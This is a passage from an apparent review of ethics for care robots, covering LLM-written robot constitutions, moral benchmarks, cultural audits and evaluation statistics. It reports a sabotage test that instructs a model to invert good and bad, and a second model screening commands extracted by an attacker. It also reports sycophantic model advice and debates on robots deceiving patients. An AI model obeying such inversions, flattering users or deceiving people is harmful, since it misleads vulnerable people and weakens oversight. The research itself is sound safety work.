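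- **Review of outputs.** They check what the robot proposes to do, or write the standards by which another program checks it.
- **Test sets.** They write situations and criteria for a good answer, which developers use to compare models.

Principles and examples in the instructions leave the model unchanged, so a care home could edit them without the maker's help. Training changes the model, but usually only its maker can do it on a large scale. A test set affects a robot only if somebody acts on the score.

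### Google DeepMind's robot constitutions

The most detailed work on written principles for robots is by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They call a list of rules in ordinary language a constitution, and they have models write most of it:

1. A model looks at a photograph of a home or office and suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
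2. An image generator makes the change.
3. The first model invents good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. A program merges thousands of such rules, leaving out duplicates and rules that introduce ethical conflicts.
5. A model invents a situation in which a rule would give a bad result, amends the rule and repeats the process.

For example, given Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being, the model generates the situation of life-saving surgery and amends the rule so that the robot must minimise harm. In GenEth, an ethicist resolves such problems, but here a model both finds and resolves them. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit the finished constitution. The highest-scoring constitution has 128 rules and about 298,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words, which is more than most care-home managers would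 check. A version with 32 rules and about 2,000 words scored only two percentage points lower.

The scores come from the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can judge if an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Its scenes come from images like those above, injury reports from American hospitals, and invented dilemmas. The collection has 2.9 million instructions but only 1,140 human labels, all in the part reserved for evaluation. A high score means that a model's judgements largely match those of the people who voted on these labels.

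Sermanet and colleagues tested each constitution in two ways. In the ordinary test, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the questions. In the sabotage test, they instructed it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Ordinary | Sabotaged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
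| Short "good person" text, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average score is almost 26 points above that of the model without a constitution, but most of that gain comes from the sabotage test. In ordinary use, the 128 rules add about four points, and a 929-character text about a good person does slightly better. Detailed rules seem to be useful mainly as protection against tampering. Amendment doesn't always help, since ten rounds of it made Asimov's laws perform worse on both tests.

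A constitution also leaves the model to resolve conflicts between duties. One generated list requires the robot always to prioritise people's safety and well-being, respect their privacy, and obtain consent before any action. If a resident refuses a heart tablet, the first rule supports telling the doctor and the other two count against it. The robot's behaviour then depends on how literally the model interprets each rule. In a live demonstration, a model with a constitution correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but it also objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It objected to cutting an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat this as a moral question on which people disagree.

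Sermanet and colleagues also tested whether a second model, given a constitution, could catch dangerous commands that an attacker had obtained from the first model in seven driving situations. With some constitutions, it caught all seven. It also did so without a constitution when its prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and a reminder that the situation was real. Having a separate check may therefore matter more than the exact rules, although seven situations are too few to settle this. The researchers intend their constitutions for research, not for robots that need safety guarantees.

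DeepMind's later benchmarks concentrate on physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which covers injuries, video, and the limits of a particular robot's body. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model tested, including GPT-5, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider those limits together with physics and images. DeepMind released a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, with a new set of robot models in July 2026. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, this version measures, among other things, whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when uncertain. Asking for help would be valuable on a ward, but none of these benchmarks tests whether a robot should report a refusal.

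### Whom should the robot help first?

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, June 2026) tests language models on dilemmas closer to those of care, in which a robot must choose whom to help first because it cannot help everyone at once. The nine scenarios combine three settings (care, education and public services) with three contrasts (many or few people, young or old, higher or lower status). In one, a therapy robot can attend to three residents with dementia or to one, and whoever waits risks severe distress. In another, a chief executive and a homeless patient both need a rehabilitation session.

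Ng and Kasneci gave the scenarios to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They used four styles of instruction and ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

For comparison they used the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Each country has a score for how strong a preference is there, compared with 116 others:

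score = (country's preference − weakest preference) / (strongest preference − weakest preference)

The United States scores 0.68 for sparing the larger group, and Japan scores 0. People in all four countries preferred on the whole to spare the larger group, the young and those of higher status, but to different degrees, so Japan's score doesn't mean that its respondents were indifferent.

The audit checks whether a model's choices put the countries in the same order. Suppose a model helps the larger group in 90% of the American runs and 70% of the Japanese runs. This pair matches the human order. If the percentages were the other way round the pair would be reversed, and if they were equal it would be a tie. Kendall's τ summarises the result:

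τ = (matching pairs − reversed pairs) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that every pair matches, and −1 means that every pair is reversed.

| Model | τ | Combinations in which all 100 runs gave the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.01 | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.05 | 60% |
| Mistral Large | 0.32 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.07 | 53% |
| All four | 0.09 | 52% |

Among the 864 pairs, matches outnumbered reversals by only about 74, but a low τ is not necessarily a failure. A model that always helps the larger group, whatever the country, produces only ties and scores 0, even though its choice agrees with the general preference in all four countries. To score higher, it would have to help the smaller group some of the time, and more often in Japan than in the United States. Varying its choice this way would resemble the Georgia Tech robot's random draw, which pleases fewer people than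 following the majority would. Ng and Kasneci accept that ignoring culture is not the same as getting it wrong, but they worry that a rigid rule will put the same minority last every time. This is a real danger for a robot that makes the same choice daily, though taking turns would be a better remedy than chance.

The differences between models are more troubling. In the American status dilemmas, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person in 3% of runs and Gemini in 90%. GPT-4o often favoured the lower-status person in care and the higher-status person in public services. A care home that switched model suppliers could unintentionally reverse its robot's priorities.

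Ng and Kasneci also report that the models did nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese. This gap depends on their definition of success, which requires a model both to rank the country correctly and to match the general preference. On ranking alone, the models did best in Japanese, where they were correct in 44% of results, compared with 40% in Spanish, 39% in English and 37% in Chinese.

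Naming the country in the instructions made no difference on average, and asking the model to reason step by step lowered τ to −0.08. τ rose to 0.32 when the instructions also described local tendencies. Ng and Kasneci had matched those descriptions to the same Moral Machine scores they used to mark the answers, so the gain shows that models can use information about local norms when someone supplies it. Even so, the models ranked the countries correctly less often in the dilemmas about many and few. Long reasoning is also poorly suited to conversation. A robot has at most about a second to reply before people notice the delay, according to Nichols, Markelius and Gunes (2026) in *How Should I Pick a Foundation Model for My Robot?*.

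Choices about who should die in a crash may be a poor guide to who should wait for therapy, and Ng and Kasneci say they cannot verify that the preferences carry over. The answer options always appeared in the same order, with the larger group, the younger people or the higher-status person first. To check for a bias towards the first option, Ng and Kasneci subtracted the same amount from every result. This can hardly change the order of the countries, so the check would not detect a bias that was stronger in one language than another.

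### Tests of newer models

Newer models have superseded all four models in the audit. *LEASH* (November 2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and a Gemini 4 model, among others, as planners for robot arms. It deals with physical safety. The researchers kept another model, GPT-6 Luna, off the real arm because it had moved the arm unpredictably in early trials.

A smaller study from April 2026 concerns an ethical question in care, although it uses text alone and no robot. Some care homes install a fake bus stop where residents with dementia who want to leave can sit and wait. This may calm them, but it also deceives them. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, asked four models about the practice in five ways, with five repetitions each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers against seven criteria from nursing ethics, such as whether an answer mentions the deception and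 recommends honest alternatives first. Three of the five questions gave these average marks out of seven:

| Question | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request for information | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Nurse with agitated residents asks for a recommendation | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Ward manager with a supportive team asks for help installing one | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

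Kolb interprets the decline as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The table suggests a partly different explanation, because the marks barely fall until the last question, which asks for practical help rather than an opinion. A model that explains how to install a bus stop may just be answering the question. Kolb acknowledges that there are other explanations and that nobody checked the marks against those of human raters. The result still matters for a care robot, because staff will often phrase requests the way the ward manager does. If the robot then helps with a deception without mentioning the objections, it provides no ethical check on them.

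### A model compared with an ethicist

If language models already gave moral advice as good as an expert's, there would be less need for experts to correct them. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compares GPT-4's answers to 20 readers' dilemmas with those the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave in The Ethicist, his New York Times column. All the dilemmas appeared after GPT-4's release, so it could not have learned the published answers. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style.

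A pilot study in 2023 recruited 187 people: 100 from an online panel, 69 business students and 18 experts (academics and clergy). The raters did not know who had written each answer. Their ratings of usefulness on a seven-point scale did not differ significantly between the two sources. When asked to choose the more useful of two answers, people chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them took part in this comparison, so the result is compatible with a true preference from about 34% to 75%.

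The main study had 642 participants in three groups. The first group chose between a human expert and an AI before seeing any advice, and preferred the AI for 27% of dilemmas. The second saw both answers with their sources and chose the AI's 47% of the time. The third saw the answers without sources and chose the AI's 54% of the time. The difference between the second and third groups shows that people are less likely to choose an answer when they know an AI wrote it. The rise from 27% is harder to interpret because the first group was asked which adviser they would prefer, while the other two were asked which answer was more useful.

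None of these figures measures whether the advice was right. Two answers can both seem useful and recommend opposite actions, and a clear, considerate reply can hide a bad recommendation. Meincke and colleagues say that their design does not separate the substance of the advice from its presentation. A reply to the 2024 experiment by Aharoni and colleagues is titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Style matters even less once a robot acts, because a resident cannot undo a robot's call to the doctor the way a newspaper reader can ignore bad advice.

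In four of the study's dilemmas, people liked the AI less after reading its answer. Appiah had given clear directions in these cases, while GPT-4's answers were more abstract. Abstract advice is hard to turn into actions, and a robot needs to do something specific when, for example, the person beside it has refused a tablet.

Language models can fail even to predict people's moral judgements accurately. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two older models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the human ones but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions higher than people did, and bad actions lower. If a robot's program permits any action rated above a fixed threshold, it may therefore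 permit a neutral action that people would have rated below the threshold, even when the model ranks the robot's options correctly.

### Compared with learned principles and stored cases

| | Learned principle | Stored cases | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Situations that the chosen features can describe | Situations close to a stored one | Almost anything someone can put into words or show in an image |
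| Explanation | The clause that decided | The cases that decided, and their distance | Fluent text that may not reflect the cause |
| Predictability | Same duty values, same ranking | Same result, unless the design adds a random draw | Varies with chance, wording and version |

The main advantage of a language model is that it can respond to a wide range of situations. If a nurse told it that a resident hides tablets under the pillow, it could take this into account without anyone adding a feature or a rule. But it will answer just as fluently when it has misunderstood the situation. A case-based program at least calculates how far a new case is from its nearest precedent, although existing designs don't use that distance to decide when to call for help.

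Doğan and colleagues warn that a model may justify its behaviour after the fact in a way that hides the values behind it. A constitution helps a little, because the model can cite a rule. When the model cited the rule on fragile items to protect the banana, anyone could see which rule to amend. But the citation is also generated text, so it doesn't prove that the rule caused the decision.

The greatest weakness of language models as a source of a robot's moral judgements is that those judgements can change unpredictably between versions. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* finds that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. However, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* finds that GPT-4's preferences in crash dilemmas stayed much the same from March 2023 to January 2024, though its preference for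 saving the larger group was considerably stronger than people's.

A model's judgements can also change when several copies of it deliberate together. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in pairs and groups of three. For all six models tested, groups judged it more acceptable to harm one person directly for the benefit of others than a single copy did, although GPT-4.1 changed significantly only in groups of three. If experts approve the judgements of a single copy and a developer then has several copies deliberate together, the robot may act on judgements that the experts never reviewed.

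Developers can reduce some of this variation by staying on one version of the model. Nichols and colleagues describe a planned classroom robot for which the researchers choose the model before any student meets the robot and don't change it during the study. A care home could do the same and have its experts repeat their tests before each update, but its supplier would need to keep the old version available until the tests are finished.

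## How these systems are tested

Before a care home can test a robot's moral judgements, somebody has to decide which judgements are correct. Engineers can measure whether a robot bumped into a bed, but not whether it should have told the doctor about a refused tablet. The 2026 audit of language models used a public survey about car crashes as its standard, and Dargasz wrote a program to judge the bridge agent. Researchers mostly test systems built from expert opinion against more expert opinion.

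If ethicists who had no part in building a system agree with its verdicts, those verdicts are at least not one person's quirks. But comparing verdicts this way can't detect mistakes that experts share, and the result depends on who the judges are and what they are asked to judge.

### GenEth's Ethical Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Anderson and Anderson's Ethical Turing Test instead compares a machine's choices with an ethicist's. Both choose the preferable action in the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's, though Anderson and Anderson don't specify how many.

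The test of GenEth had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains in which it had learned a principle: reminding patients about medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all the questions.

| Ethicist | Answers matching GenEth's | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own ethicist | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| First outside ethicist | 25 of 28 | 89% |
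| Second outside ethicist | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Third outside ethicist | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| Fourth outside ethicist | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| All five | 123 of 140 | 88% |

Without the project's own ethicist, the total is 95 of 112, or about 85%.

Of the 28 questions, 17 used cases that GenEth had been trained on. Its method guarantees that the principle fits every training case, so these questions cannot reveal a failure to learn, but they do show whether other ethicists accept the verdicts used in training. This is useful because the project had previously assumed a consensus without measuring it. Only the other 11 questions test how well GenEth generalises, and the 88% figure combines both kinds of question.

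Only two questions in the driving domain were new, and both were close to training cases. One was about a driver slightly over the speed limit, and the other was about a driver who starts to brake for a bale of hay. Neither involved a choice between keeping the car in its lane and sparing a pedestrian, so the test could not expose the fault that ranks each of those actions above the other.

### What the 88% means

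With two options per question, guessing would match an ethicist on 14 of the 28 questions on average. The ethicist who disagreed most with GenEth matched it on 21, and a guesser would do that well only about 0.6% of the time. GenEth clearly does better than guessing, but so would cruder programs. For example, a program that always took control of the car would get four of the six driving cases in the training set right.

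Anderson and Anderson also report that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with GenEth on every question, which they take as a consensus among these ethicists. The published totals show how narrow some of the majorities were. All five agreed on 17 questions, so the 17 dissenting answers fell on the other 11, with at most two dissenters each. If *x* questions had one dissenter and *y* had two, then

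x + y = 11 and x + 2y = 17,

which gives x = 5 and y = 6. On six questions, therefore, the vote was three to two. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outsiders must have split evenly on all six, and the project's ethicist had the deciding vote.

On every question, at least two of the four outside ethicists agreed with GenEth, so no other set of answers could have scored higher than its 95 with these judges. The 15% of judgments that differed from GenEth's reflect disagreement among the ethicists and can't be counted as its errors. The ethicists agreed with one another less often than with GenEth, in 129 of 168 pairwise comparisons (77%). But a program that gave the opposite answer to any of the six tied questions would also have scored 95, so the test can't be used to tell which of these programs is better.

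A majority of five ethicists is also weak evidence of what ethicists in general think. If the profession were evenly divided on a question, five ethicists chosen at random would split three to two 62.5% of the time. Even unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. If one ethicist in five rejected a verdict, four outside ethicists chosen at random would still all accept it 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

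Anderson and Anderson expect a better score if they reword the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. This would remove misunderstandings, but it would also make the test easier by hiding considerations that GenEth's principle can't represent. If a question mentions only harm, benefit and autonomy, an ethicist who would have asked whether the patient was frightened has no opportunity to ask.

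### Matching verdicts and different reasons

The Ethical Turing Test compares actions but not the reasons for them. Dargasz regards it as essentially a request for feedback from a moral judge, and proposes that judges also inspect the reasoning behind an agent's action. Suppose two robots both report a refused heart tablet, one because missing it is dangerous and the other because it reports every refusal. The test gives them the same mark, even though only the second will also report a refused painkiller.

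*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares human and language-model judgements on 500 items, along with the reasons given for them. Several models' judgements closely matched those of the human majority, but the moral grounds given for the same verdict often differed between people and models.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a related distinction between predicting the judgements a group of people would make and reaching a judgement by validly applying a moral theory's principles to the relevant features of a case. A system can have either ability without the other, and GenEth's test measures something close to the first. Kierans and colleagues want experts from several ethical traditions to build shared data on how principles apply, and evaluators to score reasoning separately from verdicts. The experts may find it hard to build this data, since the ethics professors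 in the 2020 surveys on deception were often uncertain what a named theory implied.

A program can find some faults without a judge. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses the Ethical Turing Test alongside model checking, in which a program systematically searches for situations where a system breaks a stated requirement. A computer could try every combination of differences in GenEth's driving principle and list those in which two actions are each preferable to the other. This search would have found the pedestrian case. An ethicist would still have to say what the car should do in the cases it lists.

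### Two ethicists rate the rule-bending robot

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur instead tested their medication robot by having two ethicists rate its behavior. The ethicists scored the robot's four characters in each of the six simulated refusals, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their average scores were 4.25 and 4.0. The only score below 3 was a 2 for the moderate robot, which kept asking a resident to take a painkiller.

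The ethicists gave the same score in 12 of the 24 pairs. They differed by one point in ten pairs and by two points in two. Since nearly all the scores were 3, 4 or 5, some matches would occur by chance. Shuffling each ethicist's scores at random would produce about eight. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.50 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.25.

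A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa is a strict measure here because it counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. Even so, a different pair of ethicists could easily have ranked the robots differently.

The instructions are a bigger problem than the small number of judges. Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take into account the robot's character, its programmed rules and the care practitioner's opinion on each case. The effect is easiest to see in the three cases where all four robots did exactly the same thing, alerting a care worker as soon as the resident acknowledged a reminder but did not take the medicine. Each cell gives the first ethicist's score and then the second's:

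| Medicine and doses already missed | Cautious autonomy | Bold autonomy | Moderate | Bold wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, none | 4, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Blood pressure, two | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Insulin, two | 5, 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

The scores measured more than conduct. The robots in each row behaved the same way, but the second ethicist's scores for the blood-pressure case range from 3 to 5. Two robots got a 3 for following the practitioner's advice. When Ramanayake and Nallur asked why, this ethicist explained that robots with such a strong preference for autonomy should have acted on it, even against that advice.

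These scores partly measure whether a robot acts in character, which is a sensible way to test whether the character settings work. But by that standard, a robot with a bad character could earn a 5 by consistently behaving badly. A resident's family would want to know whether the robot should have called someone, and the answer doesn't depend on a setting the resident has never heard of.

The ethicists also see the practitioner's opinion, and one who is unsure may defer to someone with more than ten years in elder care. The score would then count the practitioner's view twice. Ramanayake and Nallur could separate these effects by having some ethicists rate the same actions without knowing the character or the practitioner's advice.

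### What laypeople think of a refused medicine

Larger studies have surveyed people with no special expertise. For *Ethics 4.0* (2023), Soares, Piçarra and colleagues had 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, each read one of eight versions of a short story. Lena, either a nurse or a nursing robot, provides home care to a woman who has no cognitive problems and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking the medicine or the harms of not taking it, and then either respects the refusal or tells the woman she will have to take it.

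| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Lena respects the refusal | Lena overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

People found it more acceptable to respect the patient's refusal, equally so for the nurse and the robot. Yet they rated Lena as slightly more competent and trustworthy when she overrode the patient. Surveys about robots often include trust because it is easy to measure, but a developer who used it to choose between the two versions of the robot would pick the one that overrode the patient, which people found less acceptable.

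The acceptance score is not purely moral, because two of the 16 statements it averages are that Lena is sympathetic and that she is nice. If the ratings of those two statements differed as much as the warmth ratings did, they would account for about 0.19 of the 0.62-point difference, leaving most of the preference for respecting the refusal.

The story also omits what the medicine is for, so the study can't show whether people would make an exception for a heart tablet. Soares and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and acquaintances, and only 11.5% of them had ever needed care. Lena can never tell a doctor, so the study doesn't cover the choice that medication robots most often face.

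### How framing changes the judgements

Framing means presenting the same conduct in a way that emphasises one aspect of it. In the story about Lena, whether she talked about benefits or harms did not affect acceptance, but it did affect trust. Overriding the patient made her seem more trustworthy when she talked about benefits (5.54 against 5.01), but made no difference to trust when she talked about harms.

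In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, Banks and Koban (2021) tested whether the general principle a robot states affects how people judge its conduct. They showed 410 people videos of a humanoid robot called Ray, which first stated one of five rules: to do what helps itself, helps others, is logical, is good or is normal. Ray then described seven morally ambiguous actions, such as cheating in a trivia game against someone who was also cheating. The stated rule had no overall effect on how good people thought the actions were, how responsible they held Ray or how much they trusted it.

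Banks and Koban repeated the experiment with 76 students in the same room as the robot, Ray, before the pandemic cut it short. Again they found no overall effect. In one of the seven situations, students held Ray less responsible if it had promised to do what is normal, but with so many comparisons this could be chance. Some participants also may not have taken in the robot's rule. A third of the online participants couldn't pick it from a list straight after hearing it, and about half of the students couldn't at the end of their session.

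The two ethicists who rated the medication robot responded to its character, but they had instructions to consider it. Test instructions may therefore influence a judge more than anything the robot says about itself.

A robot's appearance can also affect how people judge its decisions. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality* describes a University of Helsinki study in which people judged a moral decision less ethical when a very humanlike robot made it than when a person or an ordinary-looking robot did. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found further evidence that people blame robots more than humans for failing to act. People might see a robot that only records a patient's refusal as failing to act, although Soares and colleagues found no penalty for a robot that respected the patient's wishes. Ratings of a simulated robot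 or a written case may not carry over to the physical robot that patients eventually use.

### What a better test would need

People other than the developers should write the test cases, and the system should not have learned from any of them. The choice of cases can matter more than the choice of judges. In *When I Choose for You*, Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska had 20 people advise a research assistant on 42 moral dilemmas by choosing between a rule-based and a utilitarian answer. The answers varied almost seven times as much between dilemmas as between people, though the sample was small and no robot took part.

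A convincing test also needs many cases. If a system makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With GenEth's 11 new questions, even a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate as high as 24%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases. For serious errors, such as ignoring a missed dose of insulin, even 1% may be too high.

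The robot's choices should be judged by people who had no part in the system, and each judge should give a verdict before seeing the robot's choice or anyone else's opinion. A larger panel is less likely to favor the robot by chance. If ethicists were evenly divided, at least four out of five would agree with the robot 19% of the time, but at least 15 out of 20 would do so only 2% of the time. The panel should also include care workers and residents, with separate results for each group, because an overall average could hide an action that every resident disliked.

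Matching the judges 85% of the time is an excellent score if the judges agree with each other 77% of the time, but a poor one if they agree 99% of the time. A report should give both figures and list the cases that divided the judges. It should also count serious errors separately, because a system that matches the judges on 290 of 300 cases could still make all ten of its errors in cases involving insulin.

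On a ward, the robot has to work out from speech and movement that a patient has refused a tablet, whereas a written test case includes that fact. The patient also reacts to what the robot does. A trial could begin with actors playing residents and sweets in place of tablets, then continue with real residents while a nurse supervises and can veto any action. The judges would watch recordings, including cases where the robot misheard, and the residents would describe how the robot's actions felt to them.

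Some recent experiments rely on videos. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examines a realistic problem, in which a family's robot and its user remember different times for taking a medicine, but the participants watched a video and imagined themselves as the user. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) compares caregivers' perspectives using videos of robots that deliver supplies, lift patients, monitor vital signs and help people move.

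*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) comes closer, because people took part in person in its experiment on robots that are aware of human values. The 17 participants, whose average age was 28, were students and researchers from the Ghent University building where the experiment took place, and one of their tasks was to describe pictures on a screen. None of these three studies, nor the published evaluations of GenEth and the rule-bending robot, takes a robot that learned its norms from experts and tests it with the people it is meant to serve.

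## What a robot should do when experts disagree

An older woman learning to sort her tablets into a weekly box has just put one in the wrong compartment and is close to giving up. The robot teaching her can point out the mistake or tell her that she is doing well. Experts disagree about whether a robot may give false encouragement to keep someone at a useful task, and a robot that learns from their judgements has to act while they still disagree.

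### The debate over false encouragement

Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, argue that robots should be allowed to deceive people, but only when the deception benefits the person deceived rather than the deceiver. They point out that doctors already give placebos, and rescuers play down a victim's injuries to keep the victim cooperative.

In one experiment, 34 people with an average age of 69 sorted pills into weekly organisers while answering ten memory questions. A Nao robot reacted to each answer with a happy or disappointed gesture. For half of the participants, the gestures were accurate. For the other half, the robot began to react happily to wrong answers once a person had given several. The deceived participants reported less frustration, time pressure and effort.

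The deceived participants averaged 5.3 correct answers on the memory questions, compared with 6.6 in the honest group. Shim and Arkin report that this difference was not significant (p = 0.5), but if the groups were about equal in size, the published averages and spreads would give a p-value below 0.05. Either one of the figures is wrong or the deceived participants really did worse. The robot gave false praise only about the memory questions, so it never told anyone that a badly sorted box was correct.

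Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, are more cautious. They argue that deception doesn't require an intention to deceive, because it depends on what the deceived person comes to believe. For example, some people with dementia believe that a toy doll is a real baby and give up their own bed for it, which the toy's makers never intended. Good intentions therefore don't excuse a robot's designers. In their view, deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. People may neglect human company for a robot that seems to care about them, or trust a robot with decisions it cannot make well. They are particularly concerned about robots that seem able to make moral decisions, so a robot with an ethics program could mislead people just by appearing wise.

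Sharkey and Sharkey accept that some robot deception is harmless fun and that some improves health, although Cruz and colleagues wrongly describe them as holding that it is never acceptable. For sensitive uses, such as the care of vulnerable older people, Sharkey and Sharkey suggest a default ban that a manufacturer could lift by providing convincing evidence of benefit, much as drug companies must. Lower frustration among 34 volunteers would probably not be enough to lift it.

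Andreas Matthias takes a position between these two. According to *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), robot deception is permissible, and sometimes morally indicated, if it meets four criteria. In *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) summarise these as requiring that the lie be in the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy, cause no harm and be transparent. Praise that helps the woman learn to sort her own tablets could increase her autonomy. The no-harm criterion would forbid praising a wrongly filled box if she will take her medicine from it, but might allow the same praise if she is practising with sweets. The robot could make its lie transparent, despite the apparent contradiction, by warning her at the start that its praise will sometimes be more kind than accurate. It is unknown whether the praise would still encourage her after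 that warning.

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, classifies deception by what the false signal is about. The robot's remark about the box concerns something outside the robot, and Danaher thinks the same rules should apply to it as to a human instructor's remark. A proud gesture, by contrast, suggests a feeling the robot may not have. Danaher argues that this usually isn't deception. On this view, we can only judge other people's feelings by their behaviour, so we should judge a robot's signals by whether they are consistent and complete. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* reports that researchers disagree about this, and that some think such displays leave people open to manipulation.

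Danaher is most worried about robots that conceal something about themselves. Suppose the robot praises the woman while secretly recording her mistakes for a report to her family. If it has become a companion she shares her life with, Danaher would call this a betrayal, because companions owe each other loyalty. Danaher adds that a companion could also damage the relationship by constantly misleading its user about other things.

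All four positions allow false encouragement only under some conditions, most of which concern what happens to the learner. Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Shim and Arkin look for a strong motive to help, whereas Sharkey and Sharkey want evidence that the help works before the robot reaches vulnerable people. Robert Sparrow, whom Sharkey and Sharkey cite, takes a stricter view. He holds that imaginary relationships with robots violate a duty to see the world as it is, which would count against a comforting illusion even if it did no harm.

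### Facts, features and weights

When two experts give opposite answers about the pill sorter, the right remedy depends on what they disagree about.

Two experts may disagree about the facts. One may expect false praise to keep a patient practising, while the other may expect her to find out and stop trusting the robot. Cruz and colleagues cite several studies in which people who knew that a robot had deceived them trusted it less. The experts may also be imagining different patients. According to Cox and colleagues, the usual advice to carers is to keep people in the early stages of dementia in touch with reality, but doing this in the later stages can cause distress. Researchers can settle factual disagreements with experiments or a fuller description of the patient.

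Experts may also disagree about which features of an action are ethically relevant. For example, they may disagree about whether a false belief counts against an action if nobody is worse off for it, or whether it is bad to patronise someone who never notices. The experts need to argue about these questions, because no experiment will answer them. If they accept a new feature, the robot's program needs a way to represent it.

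Even if experts agree on the facts and the relevant features, they may disagree about how much weight to give each feature, such as how much frustration a robot must prevent to justify a small lie. More information may not settle the disagreement. The experts then need a fair procedure for deciding, or they can leave the decision to the learner.

People often combine these considerations. In Cruz and colleagues' surveys, the people who opposed all false encouragement worried mainly about fatal mistakes. But in the survey that described the robot in text, 38% of their explanations were that the robot must always tell the truth. That objection would apply even if the learner practised with harmless sweets.

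GenEth can help locate a disagreement. Anderson and Anderson say that it reveals whether ethicists differ about the relevant features, the degree to which an action has them, or their relative weights. But a difference in degree can have two causes. If one ethicist scores false praise at −2 for harm and another at −1, they may expect different numbers of sorting mistakes, or expect the same number but differ about how bad that is. The software records the same two scores either way, so somebody still has to ask the ethicists why they chose those scores.

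### Acting only where ethicists agree

Anderson and Anderson propose that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. This would keep a robot from imposing one side of a moral controversy on a vulnerable person. Under this rule, the robot would leave the question of false encouragement to someone else.

But the woman is still waiting for a response. If the robot has praised every correct tablet so far, she will take its silence to mean that this one is wrong. If it has said nothing all morning, she may take its silence as approval. The robot could also tell her the truth, or call a nurse while she waits. Each of these options affects her, and some experts would object to each.

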